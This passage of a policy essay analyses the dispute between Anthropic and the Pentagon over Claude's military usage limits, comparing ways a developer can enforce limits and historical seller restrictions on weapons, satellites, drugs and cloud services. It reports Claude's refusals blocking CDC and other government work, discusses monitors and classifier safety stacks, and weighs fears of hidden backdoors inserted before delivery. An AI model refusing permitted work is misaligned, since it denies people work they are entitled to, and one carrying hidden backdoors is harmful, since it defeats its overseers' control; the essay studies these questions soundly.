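None of the experiments tested a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself, which is what Anthropic's limit forbids. They were closer to tests of planning and advice, which Anthropic allowed. If they show that language models are too erratic for matters of life and death, they are evidence against uses that both sides had accepted, and Anthropic would have to defend those uses by saying that a human checks the output. The researchers also used public models, which their developers have since replaced, rather than the versions made for the military. The studies support the claim that a model's behaviour in one test is a poor guide to its behaviour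 in another. They offer very little evidence either way on whether Claude could safely choose targets.

### Reliability and sovereignty

All such evidence is irrelevant if Amuse on X is right that the argument from reliability confuses reliability with sovereignty. The essay argues that the military already tests its aircraft, missiles and intelligence tools, and that an "any lawful use" clause leaves those tests and the rules on human judgment in place. It adds that the Pentagon can correct or replace a model that proves unreliable.

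The usual answer is that a developer may know of failures that the military's tests miss. This has happened with ordinary weapons software. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile-defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office reported in 1992 that a rounding error in the system's timekeeping had grown to about a third of a second over 100 hours of continuous operation, so the radar looked for the Scud in the wrong place. Army officials had assumed that nobody would run a battery for that long. Israeli forces had noticed the problem and told the Americans two weeks before the attack. The Patriot project office then warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long was too long. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

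The Patriot case shows that armed forces can test a system and still miss a fatal fault, because soldiers use it in a way the testers did not expect. Other users may find the fault first. A developer that hears from thousands of customers is well placed to learn of such faults, and Anthropic may well know of failures in Claude that no Pentagon test has produced. But the soldiers at Dhahran needed a precise warning, such as an instruction to restart the system every eight hours, and no one would have needed authority over the war to give it.

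The developer of a language model may be unable to give a precise warning. It may only be able to say honestly that the model sometimes fails in unfamiliar situations, which is less useful to the buyer than a limit stated in hours. This is the best argument for ruling out a whole category of use, not just the uses affected by known faults, but the Pentagon could impose that ban itself.

Amuse on X is therefore right that knowing about a fault does not give a company authority over the armed forces. The government has that authority, but it does not entitle the government to the company's endorsement. A president may be entitled to send pilots up in an aircraft that its maker considers unsafe, but the maker doesn't have to certify the aircraft or agree to supply more for that purpose.

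### The "black box" in court

Both sides in the litigation accept that nobody can fully predict what Claude will do. At the appeals court hearing on 19 May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and was "still unpredictable", Bloomberg Government reported. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", a system whose workings nobody can readily inspect. According to Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*, one of the panel's main questions was whether this feature justified the designation. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the software might contain red lines "that the government isn't aware of".

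Anthropic concedes in its brief that Claude, like all AI models, can produce inaccurate results and behave unpredictably. It presents the usage policy as one of its tools for managing that risk. Anthropic treated unpredictability as a reason to keep the model out of two kinds of work, while the government treated it as a reason to keep the company out of defence systems altogether.

The word "unpredictable" covers both the worry that a model may make honest mistakes and the worry that somebody may have tampered with it. Every developer's models make honest mistakes, and the government conceded in the district court that Claude is no riskier than any other black box. Such mistakes alone therefore can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and kept its competitors, so the government had to add that it didn't trust the company. That argument has some merit, because a buyer who can't inspect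 a product has to rely more on the seller. But the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of "maliciousness", and Anthropic argued in its brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Katsas writing the opinion and Henderson dissenting.

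The black box argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the military can rely on its own tests. In his memo of 2 March, Michael warned that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases or backdoors. The district court observed that the record did not explain why the Pentagon's tests would fail to find such biases. Michael had much less to fear if the tests would find them, but if they would miss them, Anthropic had a point about autonomous weapons, because a hidden bias in a weapon is dangerous even when the developer is friendly. Three days before the memo, the Pentagon had still been demanding to use the same model for every lawful purpose.

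## How a usage limit works once the product is delivered

A developer can veto a military operation only if it has some way to stop it. Some usage limits exist only in a contract, while others are technical restrictions that the developer builds into the product or the service that runs it. The developer's control depends largely on where the product runs. An army runs a delivered model on systems it controls, and the developer may never have access to that copy again. With a hosted model, the army sends requests over a network, and the developer keeps access to the systems that run the model.

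### Five ways to enforce a limit

Suppose a contract forbids an army from letting a model choose targets without human approval, but a unit short of officers connects the model directly to its armed drones. The outcome depends on how the developer enforces the ban.

| Means of enforcement | Who notices the breach | Who can stop it | How fast | Effect in mid-operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term alone | The army, and the developer only if someone tells it | The army | Perhaps never | None |
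| Trained refusals | The operator, if the model refuses | Nobody has to act | At once | The task fails unless the operator rewords it or uses other software |
| Filters that block requests | Whoever runs the filter | Whoever runs the filter | In about a second, if the filter recognises the request | The task fails but other work continues |
| Hosting with revocable access | The developer, if it monitors use | The developer | Minutes, once it decides | All work on the model stops |
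| Refusal to supply the next version | The developer, if it learns of the breach | Nobody, while the present model still works | Months or years | None |

A contract term that bans a use has most of its effect before the operation. Military lawyers may read it when the army plans the system, and a contractor's engineers may decline to build the connection. Once the drones are in the air, the ban works only if the unit chooses to obey it.

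Trained refusals work even on an isolated network, because the developer puts them into the model before delivery. But a model usually receives only the request, not information about how people will use the answer. A request to identify a tank in a photograph looks the same whether an officer will check the answer or a drone will fire based on it. Similarly, an agency could conduct surveillance by building files on a whole population from millions of harmless-looking questions. Refusals are therefore a poor way to enforce either of Anthropic's limits. The developer could train the model to refuse all such questions, but the army would then lose many uses that the contract allows.

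A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and can block them. The developer can change it without training a new model, and the filter can look for patterns across many requests. But if the army runs the filter on its own systems, it can probably switch the filter off.

A developer has the most power during an operation if it hosts the model, because it can then suspend the army's account. But suspension would also stop the army from using the model for fuel deliveries and missile defence. A developer that objected to the drones would therefore have to tolerate them or endanger soldiers who had nothing to do with the drones.

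Refusing to supply the next version has no effect that night, but it may matter most over several years. The army can reword a request or switch off a filter, but neither gives it a better model, so it has to find another supplier or fall behind armies with newer models.

### What Anthropic could do to Claude Gov

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. According to the undisputed evidence in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role in deploying a model on Pentagon systems ends when it provides the model to the department or to a main contractor. The delivered model does not change or degrade by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no "back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff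 cannot log in to a Pentagon system to change a running model.

The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that check for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. If a unit connected Claude Gov to its drones, Anthropic would probably not find out, and it could not stop an attack if it did. It would have a claim for breach of contract and could decline to supply the next model.

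Trained refusals complicate this account. Anthropic's two military limits were purely contractual, but the company also shapes Claude's behaviour through training. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains the model on a constitution, a document that sets out principles for its behaviour. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, said these values include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". A model with that training might refuse a surveillance task even if the contract allowed it. Anthropic says in its brief that it can influence the Pentagon's use of Claude "only prior to operational deployment", which is when training takes place.

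The government's best example of unwanted refusals comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had trouble with the commercial version of Claude. The model may have refused because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble questions about biological weapons, although the court's account does not give the reason. The district court found nothing to suggest that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly. The D.C. Circuit took the refusals more seriously, writing that Claude's restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once.

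The episode shows that a trained refusal can hold up an agency's work without anyone at the developer deciding to interfere. Such a delay would do much more harm in a battle than in an office. But the agency was using a model that Anthropic had set up for the general public. The Pentagon tests Claude Gov before using it, so it has a good chance of finding such refusals early, though it is less likely to find those that appear only in rare circumstances.

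### The claims in the Michael memo

Michael's four-page memo of 2 March is the only analysis in the record behind the designation. He warned of interference during an operation, hidden biases or backdoors, and "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

The evidence about static models undermines the claims about drift and interference mid-operation. In the district court, the government stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could disrupt a deployed model. On appeal, Michael filed a further declaration listing ways Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery. One was through Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that these engineers get access only if the Pentagon grants it, and that they work under the Pentagon's supervision. An engineer with access could do damage, but so could an engineer from any other contractor,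 and the Pentagon can withdraw the access.

The possibility of a hidden change before delivery is harder to dismiss. The district court pointed out that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and may keep the old one, and that the government did not claim its own audit of Anthropic's software had found any wrongdoing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's answer that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Both courts have a point, but about different lengths of time. The old model is enough for an operation that lasts a day, but a Pentagon that wants up-to-date AI for ten years has to accept many new versions, and each one gives the developer another chance to shape the model.

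An "any lawful use" clause would not remove that risk, since a saboteur could sign it too. The government accepted this when it told the district court that it feared secret changes "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". But it had also said that it would not have acted against Anthropic if the company had agreed to the clause. The two statements are compatible if the government saw agreement more as a sign that the company would cooperate than as a safeguard.

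### The telephone call and the question about an operation

Anthropic could not switch Claude Gov off, and nothing in the contract could have stopped the model from running. Michael's account of the December meeting, in which the Pentagon would have to telephone Anthropic for an exception, suggests that the company had such control, but a call would have affected only whether a use was permitted.

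Even in the missile attack with 90 seconds to respond, permission by telephone would have made little difference, because nobody can connect a language model to a missile-defence system that quickly. A call during the attack could not have added Claude if contractors had left it out months earlier because of the ban, and the system would have worked without a call if they had included it anyway. Any harm the ban did to the defence would therefore have come at the design stage. A call would matter more where staff can improvise, for instance by giving Claude a new task within a few hours, because a careful commander might wait for permission. Anthropic denies asking for such calls, and according to its brief it proposed contract wording that disavowed any operational veto.

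Michael also relied on a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about a military operation. This was apparently the question to Palantir about the Maduro raid. According to Bot Mutiny, he wrote that it "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

The district court could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the use was wrong or illegal, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop the use. He described the use in his memo as clearly permitted under the existing terms, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

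Anthropic's question is evidence that it had little control, since a company that could see how the military used its model would not need to ask. But the question could still have worried Palantir, which would need new versions of Claude and might have wondered whether Anthropic would supply them if it disliked the answer. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Anthropic could have avoided some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance who could raise such questions and with whom.

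### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their agreement in a few days. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI has disclosed some of the wording, and Tillipman has analysed it. The agreement allows any lawful use and refers to existing rules on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance, intelligence oversight and the military's role in law enforcement.

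OpenAI says the agreement refers to these rules "as they exist today". If so, the present rules would still apply under the agreement even if the government later loosened them. This could matter for the directive on autonomous weapons, which the White House has told Hegseth to update. But Tillipman notes that nobody can judge how this would work without seeing the full agreement.

After employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position and some users began a boycott, Altman announced amendments on 2 March. The new wording provides that "the AI system shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

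Tillipman finds two weaknesses in the surveillance wording. It begins with "consistent with applicable laws", so the ban may go no further than existing law. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for surveillance that someone can describe as a by-product. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and it produces profiles of 200 Americans. The analyst did not set out to watch Americans, so the government could say no breach occurred. Anthropic would have had a better argument in such a case under the ban it wanted, which was separate from the law.

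OpenAI may nevertheless have kept more practical control than Anthropic had. The company says it supplies the model only through the cloud, so the Pentagon does not get a copy. It also runs a "safety stack", a set of technical controls that includes classifiers, which sort requests or answers by type. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers and independently check whether anyone has crossed its red lines, and that staff with security clearances are involved. If the unit with the drones were using this service, OpenAI might see an unusual stream of requests and block it within seconds. Cloud hosting also makes some autonomous weapons impractical, because a drone that loses its link can no longer reach the model.

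These controls have limits too. OpenAI can see the requests, but it may not know whether an officer reviewed the answers before anyone fired. Tillipman also asks which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked a use that the "any lawful use" clause allows. Hegseth's January memo against usage constraints suggests the clause would. Altman told OpenAI's employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped the quality of the company's models would persuade the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". OpenAI's control may therefore last only as long as the Pentagon wants its models enough to tolerate the safety stack.

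Tillipman thinks the government accepted this arrangement because it removes the risk that a company will disable a model during an operation. The agreement may well remove OpenAI's right to do so. But by OpenAI's own description, cloud hosting gives it a technical means to do so that Anthropic never had on Pentagon systems. If officials had cared mainly about technical means, they should have worried more about OpenAI. They seem to have cared more about who had the right to decide, or to have trusted OpenAI not to disable its models.

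Google and xAI have also accepted a lawful-use clause. Such a clause does not settle who hosts a model or runs its filters, so two companies could accept the same clause and keep very different amounts of control. Altman told his employees that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." Because this is a rival's prediction, it is poor evidence of what xAI agreed to.

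The same approach may spread beyond the military. By March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, had drafted a contract clause that would bar AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of their supplier's "discretionary policies". Under such a clause, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention might have put the supplier in breach.

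### Why contract remedies come late

Suppose a developer learns in June that an agency used its model in March to compile files on Americans, which the contract forbids. Under an ordinary federal contract, the dispute would follow the Contract Disputes Act process. Tillipman explains that the contractor must typically keep performing in the meantime and usually wins only money. The case may take months or years. Money is also a poor remedy here, because the people in the files suffered the harm and the developer may have no loss to claim.

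Anthropic's $200 million agreement was an "other transaction", a flexible form of agreement that the Pentagon can use for prototypes and that falls outside the standard procurement rules. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to these agreements, so the parties have only the dispute procedures they negotiate. A developer with enough bargaining power could seek a better process than the usual one, such as a ruling by a neutral expert within 48 hours. A developer that fails to negotiate a procedure may have no clear way to resolve a dispute.

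Enforcement is even harder when a contractor stands between the developer and the military. If the limit appears only in the two companies' agreement, the developer would probably have to complain to the contractor, which may have no power over the troops who violated the limit.

The developer may also have a right to end the agreement, but doing so cannot undo what has already happened, and it withdraws the model from every permitted use. The government might also prevent the developer from leaving. Tillipman cites Washington Post reporting that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

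A contractual limit can still influence behaviour, because officials and contractors generally try to keep their agreements, and a leaked breach would embarrass them. The Pentagon's conduct suggests that it took the limits seriously. It could have ignored terms that Anthropic had no way to police, but it spent months trying to remove them. (It may also have objected on principle to signing them.)

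Anthropic answers the charge that it holds an operational veto by saying that it cannot see or stop anything the Pentagon does with Claude. If so, its limits give Americans little protection from an agency determined to break them in secret. Stronger enforcement would make the limits more useful, but it would also make the Pentagon's fear of a veto more reasonable. An independent inspector could reduce this conflict by checking the military's records without having the power to interrupt an operation.

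### Making the model replaceable

The Pentagon could also design its systems so that no single developer's limit matters very much. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that armed forces treat every commercial model as a replaceable part, with the aim of securing what it calls decision sovereignty. The state would decide which model does each task, when to change versions, which uses to refuse and what records to keep. It would also decide how far a model's output may influence operations and who gives final approval.

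In Wei and Shu's design, the military's workflow reaches models only through a control layer that the state owns. This layer chooses a model, which returns its answer in a standard format that the rest of the system can read regardless of which company made the model. The system then checks the answer against the military's own rules, sends it to a human reviewer, and records the model, version, prompt and any human intervention. If a model refuses a task or its supplier withdraws, the control layer sends the work to another model or to a simpler fallback. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers test whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

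A system that passed this test would weaken every means of enforcement in the table. The military could respond to a refusal, a blocked request, a suspended account or a missing update by switching models. It could also respect a contractual limit without giving up much. The control layer could keep Claude away from autonomous weapons and surveillance while other models did that work, so Anthropic's terms would barely limit the Pentagon's freedom to decide.

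Wei and Shu offer a conceptual argument and report no experiments. They also withhold the details of the proprietary system their design is based on, so it is hard to judge how well the design would work. Replacing a model is probably harder than a standard output format makes it seem, since different models given the same military scenario often recommend different things. Testers would have to check each substitute on each important task, and the Pentagon would have to pay several suppliers to keep their models ready. The plan also fails if every good supplier sets the same limit. The Pentagon evidently did not think it could switch in minutes, since in March 2026 it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude.

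Under Wei and Shu's design, a model's output must never directly trigger lethal force, and only an authorised person may turn a recommendation into action. This rule would prevent the Pentagon from using a commercial model in an autonomous weapon, much as Anthropic's limit did, but the state would own the rule and could change it without asking a company.

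## Limits that sellers have placed on other military and lethal products

People who object to Anthropic's limits often appeal to existing practice, pointing out that Raytheon does not choose targets for its missiles. But some buyers have accepted sellers' limits on missiles and rejected limits on products like radios and data storage, which is roughly the opposite of what they would do if lethality governed practice.

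### Conditions on exported weapons

Governments restrict the deadly weapons they sell more heavily than other sellers do. Under the US Arms Export Control Act, a country that receives American weapons may use them only for certain purposes, such as legitimate self-defence, and may not pass them on without American consent. The Pentagon runs a programme called Golden Sentry to verify that recipients use the equipment as the transfer agreements require, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Department of Defense Enhanced End-Use Monitoring* (2020).

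Some items get stricter checks, in which officials track each one by serial number. In Ukraine these include Javelin, Stinger and air-to-air missiles, drones and night-vision devices, the Kyiv Independent reports. The list seems to reflect how easily someone could steal an item or copy its technology, not how deadly it is. It includes night-vision devices, which have no destructive effect, but leaves out ordinary artillery shells, which have probably killed far more people in the war than Javelins have.

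Ukraine accepted these checks, but they worked badly in wartime. By June 2023, about 59% of the closely tracked equipment by value ($1.005 billion of $1.699 billion) was "delinquent", which means that officials had not inventoried it on time, not that anyone had misused it. Sen. Vance's office complained in a memo (2024) that Ukrainian forces had not inventoried any of their 68 Stinger gripstocks, the reusable part a soldier needs to fire the missile.

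The United States enforced its limits on strikes more effectively. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had secretly altered the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. Ukraine later received long-range missiles, but President Biden did not allow it to fire them deep into Russia until November 2024. The same newspaper reported in August 2025 that a new review process had given Hegseth the final say over these strikes, and that the Pentagon had turned down at least one request. Ukraine protested and lobbied but mostly complied. It also built its own long-range drones, which it could use without American permission.

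In 2022 Switzerland applied a limit on re-export and refused to let Germany send Ukraine about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft guns. Germany complied, and the German company Rheinmetall set up a new production line that began deliveries in 2023. The refusal also reduced customers' confidence in Swiss manufacturers.

A buyer may also break a condition and accept the consequences. After Turkey used American weapons to invade Cyprus in 1974, Congress cut off arms sales from 1975 to 1978. Turkey suspended American operations at bases on its territory and kept its troops in Cyprus.

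A supporter of Argument A can say that these examples are irrelevant because the United States and Switzerland are public authorities and Anthropic is not. But Hegseth doesn't answer to Ukrainian voters. When he rejects a Ukrainian strike, he takes a military decision away from the elected government that is fighting the war. The usual justification is that Americans have a stake in the decision because Russia might retaliate against them, and that they are free not to supply the missiles. A company can also argue that it is free not to supply its product.

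### SpaceX's satellite links in Ukraine

SpaceX has had more direct control over operations in Ukraine than any weapons inspector, although its product contains no explosive. SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023) explains that the company's Starlink satellites have provided internet service to Ukrainian forces since 2022, at first through private donations and a contract with a US aid agency. The Pentagon began buying the service for Ukraine in 2023. SpaceX runs the network, so it can remotely cut off an area or slow a terminal's connection.

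Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, disrupted a Ukrainian naval attack near Crimea in 2022. Early accounts said that he had shut down the company's Starlink satellite internet service. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, later corrected this, saying that the service had not been on near Crimea and Musk had refused to extend it. That refusal is closer to declining a sale than to disabling a product.

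The reports about Kherson, where Ukraine was retaking territory in the same autumn, are more serious. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, three people said Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage near the town of Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) adds that surveillance drones went dark and artillery units lost a link they used for aiming. SpaceX told Reuters that its reporting was inaccurate, according to dev.ua.

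A further dispute began in October 2026, when Ukrainian drones using Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces, started to lose their connection above about 160 kilometres an hour. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that some of the most-used drones could fly at only half their previous speed. Musk justified a restriction on the civilian service by saying that Ukraine had broken its terms with "offensive drone strikes", but the Starshield cap also slowed the drones that Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attacks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russian jet-powered drones were reaching electrical substations because the interceptors could no longer catch them.

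The written terms do not match Musk's explanation very well. He said the civilian service was for "civilian or defensive use", but the website describes Starlink as "not designed or intended for use with or in offensive or defensive weaponry" (quoted in Silverman, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, 2026). That wording also covers defensive weapons, and it reads more like a description of the product than a ban. Ukraine also disputes the breach. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, said the civilian service already cut out above 70 to 90 kilometres an hour and did not work in Russia, so Ukraine could not have used it for long-range strikes (ABC News, *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service*, 2026).

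It is still unclear who ordered the cap on Starshield. Musk said that the US government owned and controlled the system. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) cites two US officials and a Western one who agreed with him. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk himself gave the order. Trump denied making the decision. Hegseth pointed to Starshield's "terms of service", according to the headline of Carter (2026), *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*. Hegseth also said that decisions about providing the service belonged to SpaceX, according to *Мы ничего не отменили* (24 Kanal, 2026).

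Hegseth's answer is hard to reconcile with his complaint about Anthropic. In February he objected that Anthropic, which had two written limits, was seeking a veto over military operations, but in October he treated drones losing their connection during a war as SpaceX's business. The obvious difference is that the drones were Ukrainian, though he may also have been protecting the White House if the order came from there. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the inspector general told lawmakers the matter was contractual and declined to investigate.

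Zelensky thanked the Americans on 24 October for restoring the service, although Beskrestnov said the cap was still there. By 12 November both were complaining of a cap again. A SpaceX official told the defence reporter Howard Altman that nothing had changed (*Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, 2026). On 25 November a Ukrainian representative said the limits remained (Vedomosti, *Представитель Украины заявил о сохранении ограничений на работу Starshield*, 2026).

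Ukraine has kept using the service because it has nothing comparable. It is developing its own satellites, but its officials admit that they will not come close to replacing SpaceX's. American politicians have more leverage. Cohen, Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk’s SpaceX without answers*, report that a leading Democrat in Congress threatened to withhold money for SpaceX systems unless the company and the administration disclosed who gave the order. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) argues in a letter that the answer would be troubling whether a contractor made a life-and-death decision alone or the president restricted an ally's communications.

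### The F-35 and the power to repair

Lockheed Martin and its suppliers control much of what an air force needs to keep the F-35 flying, although Lockheed Martin does not tell any air force where it may fly the aircraft. When the Pentagon set up the programme around 2001, it expected the contractor to maintain the aircraft throughout its life, so it did not secure all the technical data its own mechanics would need, such as detailed repair instructions and part designs.

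As a result, military mechanics have to send some parts back to the manufacturer or wait for a company representative. The US Government Accountability Office reported that only about 55% of F-35s could fly at least one of their missions in March 2023, far below the Pentagon's goals. It blamed shortages of spare parts and a lack of repair capacity and technical data, among other things. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, called the original arrangement a serious mistake. The Pentagon has since kept buying the aircraft while trying to buy more of the data.

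Control over repair can affect operations, though it is not a usage limit because it doesn't single out any purpose. An air force with half its aircraft waiting for parts has fewer options than one whose contract forbids a single type of mission. Israel seems to have understood this early, and it negotiated the right to do heavy maintenance on its own F-35s and to install some of its own systems.

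Lockheed Martin still controls the F-35's maintenance, which is profitable, so the aircraft is a poor example of a deadly product whose maker has no control. Control over missions would be controversial, and the company has given that up. The Pentagon agreed to this arrangement by contract before it received the aircraft.

### Drugs for executions

The case most like the dispute over Claude is a civilian one. Drug makers sell sedatives and anaesthetics that doctors use every day, and American prisons have used some of them to execute people. The death penalty is lawful where legislatures have kept it, and a jury and several courts normally consider each case. Premise A1, under which accountable public authorities make decisions about force, applies here at least as well as it does to a drone strike.

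Drug makers have refused to supply their products for executions. In 2011 the American company Hospira stopped making the anaesthetic sodium thiopental after Italian officials demanded a guarantee that none from its Italian plant would be used in executions. Later that year the Danish company Lundbeck began to sell its sedative pentobarbital in the United States only through a distributor that screened orders, and buyers had to promise in writing not to resell it. Pfizer announced similar controls on seven drugs in 2016, after more than 20 other companies had restricted theirs.

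Many states looked for ways around the limits. Some bought drugs from small pharmacies that mix them to order, and passed laws to keep the suppliers' names secret. In 2017 the distributor McKesson accused Arkansas of obtaining a drug under false pretences and asked for it back. A judge briefly blocked its use, but the state supreme court lifted the order, and Arkansas executed four men the same month. In 2018 a Nevada judge halted an execution after a drug company objected to the use of its sedative. Other states changed their methods, and in 2024 Alabama became the first to execute someone with nitrogen gas.

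Officials resented the companies' influence. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2015, Justice Samuel Alito spoke of "a guerrilla war against the death penalty". Yet no state appears to have forced a manufacturer to sell. The limits delayed executions and made them harder to arrange, but did not end them.

In 2013, Missouri planned to execute a prisoner with propofol, an anaesthetic that American hospitals use tens of millions of times a year and import mostly from Europe. The European Union might have restricted exports if the state had gone ahead, and the governor called off the execution. Missouri switched to pentobarbital from a small pharmacy and executed a different prisoner within six weeks. Both drugs kill one person in an execution, so lethality can't explain why Missouri gave up propofol. The state gave it up because export restrictions would have threatened the supply of a drug that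 hospitals could not easily replace in surgery, and it could use another drug for executions.

### Two cloud arrangements in Israel

In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft had found no evidence in a May review that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians and hired a law firm to investigate.

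On 25 September Microsoft switched off particular storage and AI subscriptions that the unit was using. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that the investigators had not looked at the customer's data, because Microsoft also promises its customers privacy. They had found supporting evidence in Microsoft's own business records, such as how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the Guardian for drawing on sources with information Microsoft could not access. The company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

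The unit had apparently moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, several weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to extracts from the Guardian published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon and the Israeli military did not comment. Microsoft enforced its limit by no longer supplying the unit, but the surveillance may well have continued elsewhere.

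Israel's government had already protected itself against this sort of withdrawal in another contract. In 2021 it chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a cloud programme for its ministries and security services. The deal runs for an initial seven years and can be extended, according to Pearls and Irritations' *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*. Leaked Finance Ministry documents suggest that the companies are barred from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service, The Wire reports. They also cannot suspend or withdraw access, according to Guardian extracts published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Both companies have denied evading their legal obligations.

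The Nimbus terms work much like the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, but Israel obtained them before the sale and for a product with no destructive effect. According to the Guardian's sources, Microsoft also bid for Nimbus and did worse because it refused some of Israel's demands. If so, the companies competed partly on how much control they would give up.

### Lethality and acceptance

The table sorts products by destructive effect. It counts a limit as accepted if the buyer kept to it, however unwillingly.

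| Destructive effect | Buyer accepted the limit | Buyer rejected or escaped it |
|---|---|---|
| High | US missiles and launchers in Ukraine; Swiss ammunition; F-35 (data and repair) | Drugs used in executions |
| Low or none | US night-vision devices; Starlink and Starshield | Microsoft's cloud; Nimbus |

If more lethality meant less control for the seller, the limits in the top row would fail and those in the bottom row would hold. Three of the eight cases fit this rule: the execution drugs, the night-vision devices and SpaceX's service. The other five fit the opposite rule, under which a deadlier product leaves its seller more control. This is weak support, because coin tosses would correctly predict at least five of eight outcomes more than a third of the time.

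The result also depends heavily on how lethality is measured. If it means a product's contribution to all the deaths in a war or a prison system, Starlink belongs in the top row and the execution drugs probably belong in the bottom one. Only the night-vision devices would then fit the rule behind Argument A, and seven cases would fit its opposite. That pattern probably arises because countries at war find missiles and satellite links hard to replace. It doesn't show that anyone thought a deadlier product gave its seller a better right to set limits.

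A defender of Argument A might reasonably narrow the rule to companies that restrict missions. That would exclude the conditions on weapons and night-vision devices, which states set, and the F-35, because Lockheed Martin does not restrict missions. Among the four remaining cases, buyers rejected limits on the deadliest product, but also on cloud storage. The defender's best evidence is that no arms company is publicly known to sell a missile on condition that its own government never fires it at a certain kind of target, while software companies often attach usage limits. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) calls such restrictions "extremely common".

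This is evidence for the narrower rule, although other things could explain it. A missile maker usually has one domestic customer, which often paid for the design, and it can't export without that customer's permission. It has no consumers who might leave in protest. A company in that position would be unlikely to set limits on trucks either. Limits on deadly weapons are quite normal when the seller is stronger than the buyer, as with American missiles in Ukraine.

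The export cases undermine the claim that everybody already accepts a rule against sellers' limits on deadly products. Such a rule could still be right even if people often break it, so the cases don't prove that Hegseth, for example, should have a say over Ukrainian strikes.

### Other explanations of the pattern

Four other features of the cases might explain the results better than lethality.

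| Case | Seller | Terms clear before delivery? | Could the buyer replace the product? | Could the seller enforce the limit? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US missiles and launchers | State | Partly | No | Largely | Yes |
| Swiss ammunition | State | Yes | Not at first | By refusing later sales | Yes |
| Night-vision devices | State | Yes | Not easily | Weakly | Yes, with poor records |
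| F-35 | Company | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Execution drugs | Company | Often not | Usually | Partly | No |
| Starlink and Starshield | Company, perhaps on a state's orders | Partly | No | Yes | Under protest |
| Microsoft's cloud | Company | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it knew | No |
| Nimbus | Company | Yes, with limits ruled out | Yes, several bidders | No | No |

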